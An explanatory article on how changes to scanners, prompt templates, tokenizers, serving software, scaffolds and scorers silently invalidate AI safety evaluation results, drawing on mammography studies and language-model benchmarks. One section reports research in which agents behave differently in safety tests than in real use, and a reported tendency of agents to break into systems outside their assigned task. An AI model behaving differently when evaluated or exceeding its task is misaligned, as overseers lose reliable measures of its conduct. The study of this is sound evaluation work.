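# How Upstream Pipeline Changes Silently Invalidate Safety Evaluations, and How to Keep Results Valid

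## What a safety evaluation result depends on

Researchers in Scotland ran a commercial breast-screening AI on three years of mammograms from a regional screening service. Partway through that period, most of the service's X-ray machines received a software update. After the update, the AI marked about three times as many women to be recalled for further tests. Nobody had altered the AI, and human readers of the same images recalled women at about the same rate as before.

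A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system does harm, or could. For example, it may test whether a cancer detector misses tumours, whether a chatbot gives out instructions for a weapon, or whether an agent (a language model that acts through tools) deletes files it should leave alone. The result depends on both the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and the evaluation conditions, although people tend to cite it as a fact about the model alone. The evaluation conditions are everything besides the weights that can affect the result: the input source, preprocessing, tokenizer, settings, serving software, scaffold, tools, computing environment and scorer.

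An upstream change is a change to one of these conditions, often made by someone other than the person who relies on the result. It silently invalidates an earlier result if it makes that result untrue, or no longer comparable with newer ones, without changing anything the result's users monitor.

### Thresholds and the rates that depend on them

The AI in the Scottish case gives every set of images a score from 0 to 1 and recommends recall when the score is above a fixed value, called the operating threshold. Images from the updated machines scored higher, but the threshold stayed the same, so the AI recommended recall for more women.

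Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system catches, here the share of women with cancer whom it recalls. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. When scores drift and the threshold stays put, one of these rates usually rises while the other falls. Suppose a filter blocks any chatbot reply with a harm score above 0.8, and its makers test it on 100 harmful and 900 harmless replies. An upstream change then moves all the scores a little. With invented figures:

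| Conditions | Harmful replies blocked (of 100) | Harmless replies blocked (of 900) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 90 | 45 | 90% | 95% |
| After a change that raises scores | 97 | 180 | 97% | 80% |
| After a change that lowers scores | 70 | 9 | 70% | 99% |

With the higher scores, the filter blocks four times as many harmless replies, but anyone who checks only sensitivity will mistake the change for an improvement. With the lower scores, sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%, a drop of 20 percentage points, or 22% of the starting value.

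### One test item, from file to score

Evaluation results depend on a longer chain of conditions for language models than for most imaging systems. An invented item from a safety test for agents shows where each condition matters. The agent's task is to free disk space on a server where one folder contains a note that another team keeps its only backups there. The agent passes if it leaves that folder alone or asks before touching it.

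The item starts as stored text: the request, the folder contents and the rule for passing. A harness, the program that runs an evaluation, loads test items, calls the model or scaffold and collects the scores. Two groups that use the same benchmark name may already differ at this point. Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks independently, warns in *Why benchmarking is hard* that a shared name guarantees neither the same version nor the same implementation.

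Next, the harness puts the text into a prompt template, the fixed wording around every item. Epoch AI compared four public code libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, and found four different templates. The default temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, ranged from 0 to 1. These choices do not always matter much. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one open model, the average score stayed between 74% and 80%, and with so few questions, chance could explain that spread.

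The tokenizer then cuts the prompt into short pieces and replaces each with a number, because the model takes in only numbers. Chat models also need a chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The serving software runs the model on this input, usually at an endpoint, an address where a provider serves the model to many customers at once. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists wrong chat templates, bugs in the serving software and quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision) among the faults that can degrade a model in ways that barely show in overall scores. Epoch AI found several such faults when it sent the same questions to the same open models through different hosts. Some hosts cut replies short. In one case the setting for reasoning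 effort never reached the host, so "low", "medium" and "high" all gave the same performance.

A prompt usually reaches an agent's language model through a scaffold, the program that prompts the model, splits up tasks, keeps its memory and gives it tools. In the disk-space item, the scaffold might shorten a long folder listing and drop the line with the note. Many writers also call this program a harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a programming benchmark in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, a commercial one.

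The agent now makes a tool call, a request to list the folder's files. If the tool hides files whose names begin with a dot, and the note is such a file, the agent will delete the backups without having seen the warning. The commands run in a computing environment, typically a container, which is an isolated part of a machine with its own memory limit. Engineers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, point out that a brief rise in memory use can kill a container that would otherwise have finished its task. That lowers the model's score on a test of skill, but it could raise the score on the disk-space item. If the container is killed before the agent reaches the backups, they remain intact, and a poorly written scoring rule records a pass.

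A safety evaluation result depends on the scorer, which turns an output into a score. The scorer can be a fixed rule, a classifier, a person, or a judge model, which is a second language model that grades the first. For example, a fixed rule that checks whether a folder still exists would pass an agent that had emptied it, while a judge model given the full record of the agent's actions might fail that agent.

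Finally, the harness averages the scores into the reported number, and the evaluators must decide how to count items that did not run properly. Epoch AI counted errors as failures when it compared hosts, but it normally clears errors before publishing results. OpenAI reported results for two of its models on 477 of the 500 problems in a coding benchmark because it had trouble running the other 23. Readers cannot tell from a score such as "94% safe" how these items were handled.

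In medical imaging, a safety evaluation result depends on the input source and preprocessing, much as a result for a text model depends on the template and tokenizer. The input source is the machine that takes the picture, and preprocessing is the software that sharpens, rescales or compresses it before it reaches the model.

### Three ways a result fails

A system can change after it is tested. Say a bank tests its customer-service assistant in February and finds that it reveals another customer's details in 1 of 500 attempts. In March a developer gives the assistant a tool that looks up accounts by telephone number. The February figure is still correct for the assistant as tested, but that version no longer exists. Under the International Network's guidance, evaluators should match the conditions of use as far as is practical, but those conditions can change within a week of the test.

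The tools used to measure a model can also change, so that scores from different dates are no longer comparable. For example, a laboratory might check every quarter how often a model refuses dangerous requests. If the provider of the judge model replaces it between spring and summer with a stricter version that counts a half-answer as a failure to refuse, the measured refusal rate could fall from 96% to 91% even though the model's replies have not changed in character. The laboratory would report a decline, but the stricter judge would have given the spring replies 91% as well.

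Social scientists described this error long before language models. Education researchers often measured a group, applied a treatment, measured again and credited the treatment with the difference. Campbell and Stanley's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963) lists rival explanations that this design cannot rule out. One is instrumentation, in which a change in the measuring instrument, the observers or the scorers produces the difference, and the researcher mistakes it for a change in the pupils. Campbell and Stanley compare this to a spring scale whose spring has stretched. Their other example, essay grading, is closer to a judge model. Graders' standards may shift between the first batch and the second, so they suggest shuffling the two batches together and having them graded by people who do not know which came first.

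They classed instrumentation as a threat to internal validity, which concerns whether the treatment made a difference in this particular experiment. The bank's problem is one of external validity, which concerns what other settings a finding extends to. The distinction helps with AI systems, but the same kind of condition can fall into different categories. For example, a scaffold is part of the instrument if it exists only for the test, but part of the thing under test if it is inside a product. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* makes the related complaint that people read the same score as a property of the model, the benchmark or the agent. Anyone who cites a score has to decide which of these the claim is about before asking whether a change matters.

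Some results are wrong from the start. Suppose a company reports that its filter stops 99% of harmful replies. A year later, an engineer finds that a third of the test items had timed out and never reached the filter, and that the harness had counted every empty reply as blocked. No upstream change caused this error. Pinning, which means fixing a component to one identified version, would not have helped, because a rerun under identical conditions repeats the mistake.

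Similar errors have occurred in real evaluations. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026), a survey of harnesses, describes a widely used implementation of BBQ, a test of social bias in which "unknown" is often the right answer. The code assumed that the "unknown" answers were at fixed positions in a list. In this dataset they were not, so the harness misclassified more than 8,000 items without raising an error. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), a team audited its own study and withdrew a claim about the availability of the models it had called. The program's 60-second limit on waiting for a reply was enough on its own to produce the finding.

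### Why the failure is silent

People who rely on a result track the model's name and version, because those appear in the contract, on the product page and with the published score. Other people control most of the remaining conditions, and they rarely have a reason to tell someone relying on an old test about changes. Control is usually divided roughly as follows.

| Condition | Who usually controls it | A change that leaves the model's name as it was |
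|---|---|---|
| Input source | Hospital and equipment maker; for a chatbot, its users | New software on an X-ray machine |
| Preprocessing | Equipment maker or the firm that connects the systems | Stronger image compression |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Model developer or host | A corrected chat template |
| Settings | Evaluator or product developer, within the provider's limits | A new default for reasoning effort |
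| Serving software | Provider of the endpoint | Weights at lower precision |
| Scaffold | Product developer | A shorter memory of earlier steps |
| Tools | Product developer or an outside service | A search tool with a new index |
| Computing environment | Evaluator during the test, a cloud company afterwards | A stricter memory limit |
| Scorer | Maintainers of the harness, or the provider of the judge model | A newer judge behind the same endpoint |

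Epoch AI makes a similar distinction, noting that people who run a benchmark can choose the prompt and the scaffold but have little control over what a third-party provider does with the model.

This kind of change is easy to miss because the system usually keeps working and returning plausible scores. The Scottish researchers traced their jump to the update by reading the technical data stored with the images. Only 22.8% of the evaluation harnesses in *Towards Evaluation Engineering* can report the uncertainty in a score, so evaluators often can't tell whether a three-point drop is a real change or noise.

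### The error can run in either direction

An outdated or unrepresentative result may make a system look safer or less safe than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong guess about what the test was for. A few words in the prompt can also change the result. Naming the right or the wrong objective moved an agent's success rate substantially, in opposite directions, while telling it only that it was under evaluation made no significant difference.

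OpenAI has also reported a much larger gap, which *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites cautiously. In preliminary experiments, the measured tendency to break into computer systems outside the assigned task could fall more than 100-fold when the production scaffold and system prompt were used instead of the research set-up. The figure is OpenAI's own and applies only to that evaluation.

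*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that scaffolding can move safety scores in either direction. Gringras gave six models the same safety benchmarks directly and through three scaffolds. Two scaffolds each lowered the pooled safety score by only 0.8 percentage points. The third, map-reduce, which splits a question among several model calls and combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. But its effect on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, varied sharply between models. On identical items, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points less safe and Llama 4 score 18.8 points safer. Some of this may reflect the test more than the models, because map-reduce strips the answer options from most of the questions it passes on. Either way, a company that tested directly and then deployed with map-reduce could not correct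 its original score by subtracting a standard safety margin, because the correction would go in the wrong direction for Llama 4 on this benchmark.

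## Judging a change in scanners or image processing

The raw image from a digital X-ray detector covers a far wider range of brightness than the human eye can see. Software in the machine compresses that range, sharpens edges and reduces noise, and radiologists read the processed image. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (Goldring, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) describes how much this software varies in mammography. Each manufacturer has its own, hospitals run different versions at the same time, and some suppliers adjust the settings to suit local preferences. The processing can make the fuzzy edge of a tumour look more like the clean edge of a cyst, or make ordinary tissue resemble the specks of calcium that sometimes indicate cancer. An AI trained on images from one version may therefore score images from the next version differently, even if the breast and the machine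 are the same.

### The software update in Aberdeen

The Scottish mammograms came from 55,916 women who attended the screening service in Aberdeen between April 2016 and March 2019. The service had five X-ray machines of the same model, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, and the researchers knew of no differences between the machines when they began. They ran the AI, Mia from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on stored images, so its recommendations did not affect anyone's care.

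The first problem appeared before anyone noticed the update. Mia recommended recall for 47.7% of the women at Kheiron's preset threshold of 0.1117, while the service had recalled 5.0%. Kheiron had calibrated Mia on several kinds of machine, including an older Hologic model, but had never evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions. The researchers gave Kheiron 16,204 of the screens, which it used to work out a threshold of 0.2938 for Aberdeen.

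With that threshold, Mia's recall rate jumped partway through the study on four of the five machines, at a different time on each. The image headers showed that each jump coincided with that machine's software upgrade from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% under the old software and from 23.8% to 38.6% under the new. The first human reader's monthly rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it, and that reader's sensitivity and specificity both rose slightly.

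This is good evidence, considering that nobody planned an experiment. If a change in the women attending or the season had caused the rise in recall, it would probably have appeared on all the machines at once rather than on each machine's upgrade date.

Kheiron then set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. On the screens not used for tuning, the recall rate fell to 13.0%. Mia flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found, compared with 261 for the first human reader, but it still recalled more than twice as many women as that reader. The second threshold was harder to set because few women with cancer had attended since the upgrade, so the researchers had to supply 35 extra cancer cases from one of the upgraded machines. Anyone who recalibrates soon after an update, when a new threshold is most urgent, will face the same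 shortage of cancer cases.

The study covers one AI at one service, so the increase may not be exactly threefold at other hospitals. But a different AI's results shifted in the same direction with the same model of machine. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography AI on stored images from 115,973 women in the UK. The AI recalled 6.3% of women whose images came from the older Hologic Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of those whose images came from the Selenia Dimensions.

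### Why a stable AUC proves little

Developers often summarise a classifier's accuracy with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In screening, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen woman with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy woman, so it doesn't depend on any score threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect ranking.

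In a hypothetical example, an AI's scores for healthy women follow a standard normal curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and its scores for women with cancer follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 2.5. The AI flags women who score at or above a threshold of 1.645, which includes 5% of healthy women. A software update then adds 0.5 to every score. The AI now flags every healthy woman who would have scored at least 1.145 before the update, which raises the share of healthy women flagged from 5% to 12.6%.

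The table gives the results for an upward and a downward shift. The last two columns are for a hypothetical 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer, which is close to the rate of screen-detected cancer in Aberdeen.

| Change in all scores | Healthy women flagged | Cancers flagged | AUC | Women recalled | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 80.4% | 0.96 | 560 | 16 |
| Up by 0.5 | 12.6% | 91.2% | 0.96 | 1,324 | 7 |
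| Down by 0.5 | 1.6% | 63.9% | 0.96 | 210 | 29 |

The AUC stays the same because adding 0.5 to both women's scores cannot change which of them is higher. Mixing images from before and after the update barely changes it either. If half the women in each group had the old software and half the new, the AUC would fall from 0.961 to 0.957, and nobody would investigate a change that small. In Aberdeen, Mia's AUC over the whole dataset, with both software versions mixed, was a very good 0.95, even though Mia was recommending recall for nearly half the women at its original threshold.

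A downward shift is more dangerous than an upward one. Recalls fall by more than half, which a busy clinic may welcome. The 13 extra missed cancers are found only when the women develop symptoms or return for their next screen, which in the UK is three years later.

Kelly and colleagues ran into the threshold problem when they connected Google's AI to two London screening services, again without letting it influence care. They had set the thresholds from historical images. After about two weeks, the AI was recommending recall for 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. When the team changed the thresholds, the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AUC was 0.98, the same as on the historical images. The change in equipment was probably only part of the cause, because the two sets of images were about eight years apart.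 The human readers' habits had also changed in that time, and the mix of cases differed.

### When a machine lowers the scores

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) found something close to the downward shift in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, they ran a commercial AI, ProFound AI, which scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, on 22,673 mammograms from three models of machine at six screening sites. They first looked for the single threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity across all the machines, which was 23, and then did the same for each machine separately.

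| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Cancers | 74 | 21 | 35 |
| Median score, all mammograms | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Flagged at the general threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity at the general threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Machine's own best threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Flagged at its own threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Sensitivity at its own threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

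At the general threshold, the AI missed 12 of the 35 cancers on Philips images, whereas human readers had found 33 of the 35 in routine screening. An evaluator who looked only at the combined sensitivity for all three machines, 83.8%, could not have seen that the AI did much worse on one of them. The product's licence covered all three machines, so checking it would not have revealed the problem either.

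Lowering the threshold for Philips images to 16 raised sensitivity only to 77.1%. Part of the remaining gap comes from the rule for choosing thresholds, which gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. At 16 the AI still flagged a smaller share of Philips images than of the others, and a lower threshold would have caught more cancers but raised more false alarms. But the average of sensitivity and specificity was also lowest on Philips images, at 84.6% against 87.7% for Siemens and 86.8% for GE. This suggests that the AI is worse at distinguishing cancer from healthy tissue on those images, which would be a different fault from a simple shift in its scores. The researchers suspect that it was trained on too few Philips images. An executive at iCAD, the AI's developer, told them that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

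These figures compare different machines, not the same site before and after a change, so a hospital can't use them to predict what would happen if it replaced a Siemens machine with a Philips one. Different women attended each site, and the rate at which human readers found cancer varied between machines for reasons the researchers could not explain. The numbers of cancers are also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 65.7% figure is wide, from 47.8% to 80.9%. The researchers chose the thresholds and measured sensitivity on the same mammograms, so results would probably be slightly worse on new ones.

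Even so, the gap in scores is large enough that it could mislead radiologists. The median score for cancers found by screening was 75 on Siemens images and 28 on Philips images. A radiologist who has learned from Siemens images that a score of 28 is little cause for concern could dismiss a typical cancer on a Philips image.

### The same tissue on several scanners

Changing the threshold can correct for a shift in scores, but it can't restore a ranking that has become worse. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, measured how much ranking worsens in different types of imaging. Using seven public datasets, they trained neural networks on images from one group of scanners, usually a single manufacturer's, and tested them on images from another. On average, the AUC fell by 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT. They suggest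 that MRI is affected most because it has many adjustable settings that change the contrast between tissues, while CT is more standardised.

That ordering is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Most of the MRI figure comes from one network, which was trained to find prostate tumours on Siemens images and did no better than guessing on other makes, with an AUC of 0.505. Without that comparison, the average fall for MRI would be 0.034. The X-ray figure comes from a single dataset. The networks were also more sensitive to a change of scanner than many current products, because each was trained on images from only one group of scanners. Kheiron, for example, trained Mia on images from four manufacturers. The work is most useful now as early evidence that the size of the problem depends on the type of imaging.

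In both this comparison and the Swiss one, each scanner imaged different people, so differences between the patients may explain some of the results. Researchers can't easily rule this out with X-rays, because a second exposure gives a woman more radiation for no benefit to her. Pathologists can rule it out by scanning the same glass slide of tissue on as many scanners as they like.

Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, scanned 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on each of five scanners. They tested 14 models that turn a slide image into a list of numbers, called features. Thirteen were pathology models, most of them foundation models, which learn from large collections of slides and can be used for many tasks. Using a separate public collection of slides, the researchers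 trained small classifiers to predict tumour grade and three routine markers that guide treatment from the features. They then compared the predictions for each slide across scanners.

The AUC was similar across scanners, except that it was consistently lower on one of them for predicting tumour grade. But the predicted probabilities changed, and so did the decisions at a fixed threshold. The researchers measured how well decisions agreed across the five scanners using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. It ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the model and the task. Larger and newer models were not reliably more consistent across scanners than older ones.

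Two of the five scanners were separate devices of the same model. The models' predictions for this pair matched almost perfectly, so rescanning a slide can't explain the differences between the other scanners. The Aberdeen data suggested that image acquisition alone can move the scores while leaving the ranking nearly intact, and this study confirms it with identical tissue.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* may help explain why the ranking survives. It plots the features that one foundation model produced for the same tissue on different scanners. The clouds of points had similar shapes and differed mostly in position. This is roughly what happens in the invented example, where every score moved by the same amount.

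Developers can reduce the effect by training the model further on matched scans of the same tissue. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that this made the model much better at recognising the same piece of tissue across scanners. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) describes a related method that helped predict a lung cancer mutation, and *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also recommends matched scans. However, further training changes the model's weights, so earlier evaluation results describe a model that is no longer in use.

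Before changing scanners, a hospital mostly needs to know how many patients would get a different result from the AI. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, the protocol for a prostate biopsy AI, describes a plan to measure this. The study will compare the AI's output on 287 slides scanned on five scanners and 503 slides scanned on two, and report the percentage of slides with conflicting predictions for each pair of scanners.

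### Correcting scores without new diagnoses

Setting a new threshold in the usual way requires time and patients whose diagnoses are known. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Aberdeen service found this out in its next study. In 2023 the service used Mia live as an extra check on the mammograms of 10,889 women. Because of the earlier finding, the team paused all hardware and software changes to the X-ray machines during the study.

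But the machines were already running software version 1.10. Kheiron advised recalibrating before the start, but time and governance constraints prevented this, so the team used thresholds derived from the older images. Mia recommended recall for 14.6% of women, against 13.0% in the earlier study. De Vries and colleagues attributed the difference to natural variation or the new machine software. Mia had also been updated from version 2.0.1 to version 3, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the new machine software.

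Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, proposed a correction that needs no diagnoses at all. The team, from Kheiron and Imperial College London, called it unsupervised prediction alignment. It leaves the threshold where it is and converts scores from the new conditions to the old scale, in three steps:

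1. Collect the AI's scores for a reference set of images from the old conditions and an alignment set from the new ones. For every score, work out what share of its own set lies at or below it.
2. Match the scores that have the same share below them. If 95% of the old scores are below 0.40 and 95% of the new ones are below 0.60, then a new score of 0.60 becomes 0.40. Straight lines fill the gaps between matched points.
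3. Convert each new patient's score in this way before comparing it with the threshold.

The conversion maps a new score *s* to F_old⁻¹(F_new(*s*)), where F(*s*) is the share of a set's scores at or below *s*. It preserves the order of the scores, so the AUC doesn't change. It also returns the share of patients above the threshold to roughly what it was under the old conditions, whatever the reason for the change.

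Roschewitz and colleagues simulated a clinic that screened 250 women a week on one scanner. To imitate a manufacturer's update, they sharpened every image from a certain week onwards. They had set the threshold so that sensitivity and specificity were equal, and the sharpening upset that balance at once. With alignment, refitted every week on the previous two weeks' scores, the balance soon returned. The two-week window causes a delay, because in the first week after an update the method still relies entirely on images from before it, and in the second week half of its images are old.

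A sharpening filter is also simpler than many real updates, which can alter contrast, noise and sharpness together. The researchers' tests on real images from other manufacturers' machines are more convincing. The researchers scored these tests with Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). On IMS Giotto machines in Hungary, alignment raised the index from 0.295 to 0.651. On Siemens and GE machines, it restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity but left the index almost unchanged. A good correction needed images from only about 250 women on the new machine, and many screening services see that many within days.

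The method assumes that the patients are roughly the same as before, with about the same rate of disease. The invented AI from the earlier table recalled 560 of 10,000 women, or 5.6%, when 80 of them had cancer. Suppose the scanner stays the same, but the clinic begins to take women whose doctors have referred them with symptoms, and the number with cancer rises to 500 in 10,000. Without alignment, the AI would recall 877 women and catch 402 of the cancers, the same 80% as before. Alignment would bring the recall rate back to 5.6%, which amounts to raising the threshold from 1.645 to about 2.0. The AI would then catch only 345 of the cancers, or 69%. The scores rose because more women were ill, and alignment would remove that information as if the scanner had caused the rise.

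Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They advise clinics to monitor patients' characteristics alongside the scores, and suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it so that a person can look for other causes. If the clinic knows the new rate of disease, it can rebuild the reference set to match. They say that a clinic that doesn't know why the scores changed should investigate before letting the method recalibrate automatically.

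Alignment also can't help when a new scanner has made the AI's ranking worse, as may have happened with the Philips images in St. Gallen. The share of women recalled would return to normal, but the AI would still recall too many of the wrong ones. Checking for that requires diagnoses, which arrive within weeks for the cancers that human readers catch but can take until the next screening round for the ones they miss.

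## Judging a change in prompts, tokenizers or serving software

Other software processes a language model's input before the model runs. The chat template puts markers around the user's question and often adds a system message with the developer's standing instructions. The tokenizer splits the result into numbered pieces called tokens, and the serving software runs the model on them. The model gives every token in a fixed list a probability of coming next. The serving software picks one, adds it to the input and repeats until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply.

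Developers often release model weights at 16-bit numerical precision, and a host may round them to 8 or 4 bits to save memory.

### The same question, a different input

The template for Meta's open Llama models writes the current date into the prompt, so the input changes slightly from day to day unless the evaluator sets a fixed date, as Kaya (2026) did in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*. A date will rarely affect whether the model refuses, but a template update could just as easily add a sentence to the default system message.

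Changing the prompt template can change models' safety scores without changing how the models rank. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes tests of models that researchers had trained further on another model's outputs. More attacks succeeded against the models trained in chat format than against the originals, both with and without the chat template, but the size of the gap differed between the two conditions.

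*Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) includes a constructed example of what can go wrong with tokenizers, as one of 82 tasks for testing AI research agents. In the example, a team upgrades a software library, and its Llama 2 model, with the same weights and prompts as before, starts answering a question about the capital of France by repeating "France" over and over.

The intended cause is padding. Serving software often runs several prompts together as a batch, adding a padding token to the shorter ones until all are the same length. After the upgrade, the tokenizer puts the padding on the left and uses the end-of-text token for it. Left padding is normal when a model generates text, and does no harm if the software is set up so that the model ignores it. But when the same token marks both padding and the end of text, the software may treat padding as text, or a real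 end marker as padding. The case is invented, so it can't show how often upgrades cause this problem. It was hard to diagnose, and only 55% of the 20 agent set-ups that tried the task passed.

A team would soon notice a chatbot that repeats "France", but not a milder fault that leaves the replies fluent. Garbled replies can also improve a safety score, because a scorer that looks for harmful content will find none in them. A separate label for incoherent replies, like the one Kaya's judge model had, makes this problem visible.

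When serving software processes requests in batches, the other requests in a batch can affect a reply. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested this with a common method of running models at 8 bits. Padding a question changed 2.2–5.6% of the 8-bit models' multiple-choice answers, but at most 0.4% of the answers at 16 bits. They also gave one small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, 520 harmful requests in two different orders. The share of replies that were identical in both orders was 92% at 16 bits but only 4% at 8 bits, where 35 requests switched between refusal and non-refusal. The switches nearly cancelled out (15 one way and 20 the other), so the refusal rate moved by only about one percentage point.

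On a public endpoint, the batch depends on who else is using the service at that moment, so the evaluator can't hold it fixed. The evaluator may also have to test the endpoint to learn that the provider has changed the software. With an open model, the evaluator can more easily find which step changed. If the token IDs that reach the model are the same as before, the template and tokenizer did not cause the difference. When comparing two serving programs, Kaya ruled out these causes by sending both programs the same token IDs instead of text.

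### How often a new prompt reverses a comparison

Evaluators also change prompts on purpose, for example when they move to a new harness. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) measured how often such choices determine which of two models looks better. The study tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Yi 1.5) on five benchmarks related to alignment. It varied the prompt template, the randomness of the output, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the method of reading the answer. On four of the benchmarks, this gave 48 settings usable with all three models.

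For each pair of models, they counted the settings in which each model scored higher and divided the smaller count by the number of settings:

minority share = min(*N*₊, *N*₋) / *N*

If model A leads in 34 of 48 settings and model B in the other 14, the minority share is 14/48, or 29%. A share of zero means that none of the settings reverses the ranking. The table gives the least stable pair of models on each benchmark.

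| Benchmark | What it tests | Settings | Settings that go against the majority | Rankings of the three models that occurred (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Repeating common falsehoods | 48 | 23 | 5 |
| BBQ | Social bias in answers | 48 | 21 | 4 |
| ToxiGen | Recognising implicit hate speech | 48 | 17 | 5 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous | 48 | 14 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Preference for stereotyped sentences | 12 | 3 | 3 |

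On XSTest, an evaluator could have published any ranking of the three models by choosing the settings. One of the six rankings appeared only at a fairly high level of randomness, which is less usual for these benchmarks, but the other five appeared at lower levels.

The count gives a lead of one question as much weight as a lead of fifty. Two models of about the same quality will swap places easily, and their order means little anyway. Some of the reversals also come from mixing two methods of reading the answer. On TruthfulQA, the verdicts never reversed when Li and colleagues took all answers from the probabilities of the options, but 13 of 36 settings still went against the majority when they took all answers from the model's written text.

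The differences in their comparison of evaluation packages are harder to dismiss as small. They ran one Qwen model through three widely used packages with nominally identical settings, and its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. Each package drew its own sample of 300 questions, and the packages defined the answer differently, so a laboratory that switches packages shouldn't plot its old and new scores as one series.

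Larger models' scores change less, at least under the kind of prompt edit that a software change might make by accident. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the prompts of popular benchmarks without changing their meaning, then recorded the worst result for each type of alteration. Extra quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt lowered average scores across six multiple-choice benchmarks by 0.8 points for GPT-5, 1.9 points for Claude Opus 4.5, and between 5.4 and 21.6 points for the open models. Typos and other changes within words lowered the two commercial models' scores more, by 9.3 and 6.5 points respectively. A template update is unlikely to add typos, but users often make them, so a benchmark with clean text may overstate how well a model will do in real use.

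Romanou and colleagues also report that a single alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Even one swap between neighbours counts as a change, so the effect is smaller than that figure suggests. Their evidence is mostly about capability, since TruthfulQA is their only benchmark that bears on safety. Newer models have since replaced both commercial models they tested.

### How much of the effect comes from scoring

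In *Brittlebench*, the open model Llama 3.1 8B lost 21.6 points when stray characters surrounded the prompt, but none when the prompt was reworded. This looks more like trouble with the answer format than a loss of knowledge. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts arises because rigid scoring rules mark right answers wrong when the model gives them in an unexpected form.

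To test this, they gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, each in 12 prompt templates, and scored the answers in two ways. They used each benchmark's usual rule, which picks the most probable option or extracts an answer by pattern, and a judge model, which checked whether the reply meant the same thing as the correct answer. On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under the usual rule ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

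The effect doesn't depend on using a language model as the judge. On a mathematics benchmark where the usual scoring rule already recognised equivalent expressions, that rule's rankings were as stable as the judge's. People who checked 600 answers per benchmark also mostly agreed with the judge.

This is strong evidence against taking a drop at face value after a prompt edit. But individual answers can change even when the average doesn't. According to the human labels, 27% of the questions had at least one template that changed whether the answer was correct, rising to 48% on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest of the multiple-choice sets. Under the judge's scoring, the rankings of the four open models on GPQA-Diamond were also fairly unstable, with an average correlation of 0.50.

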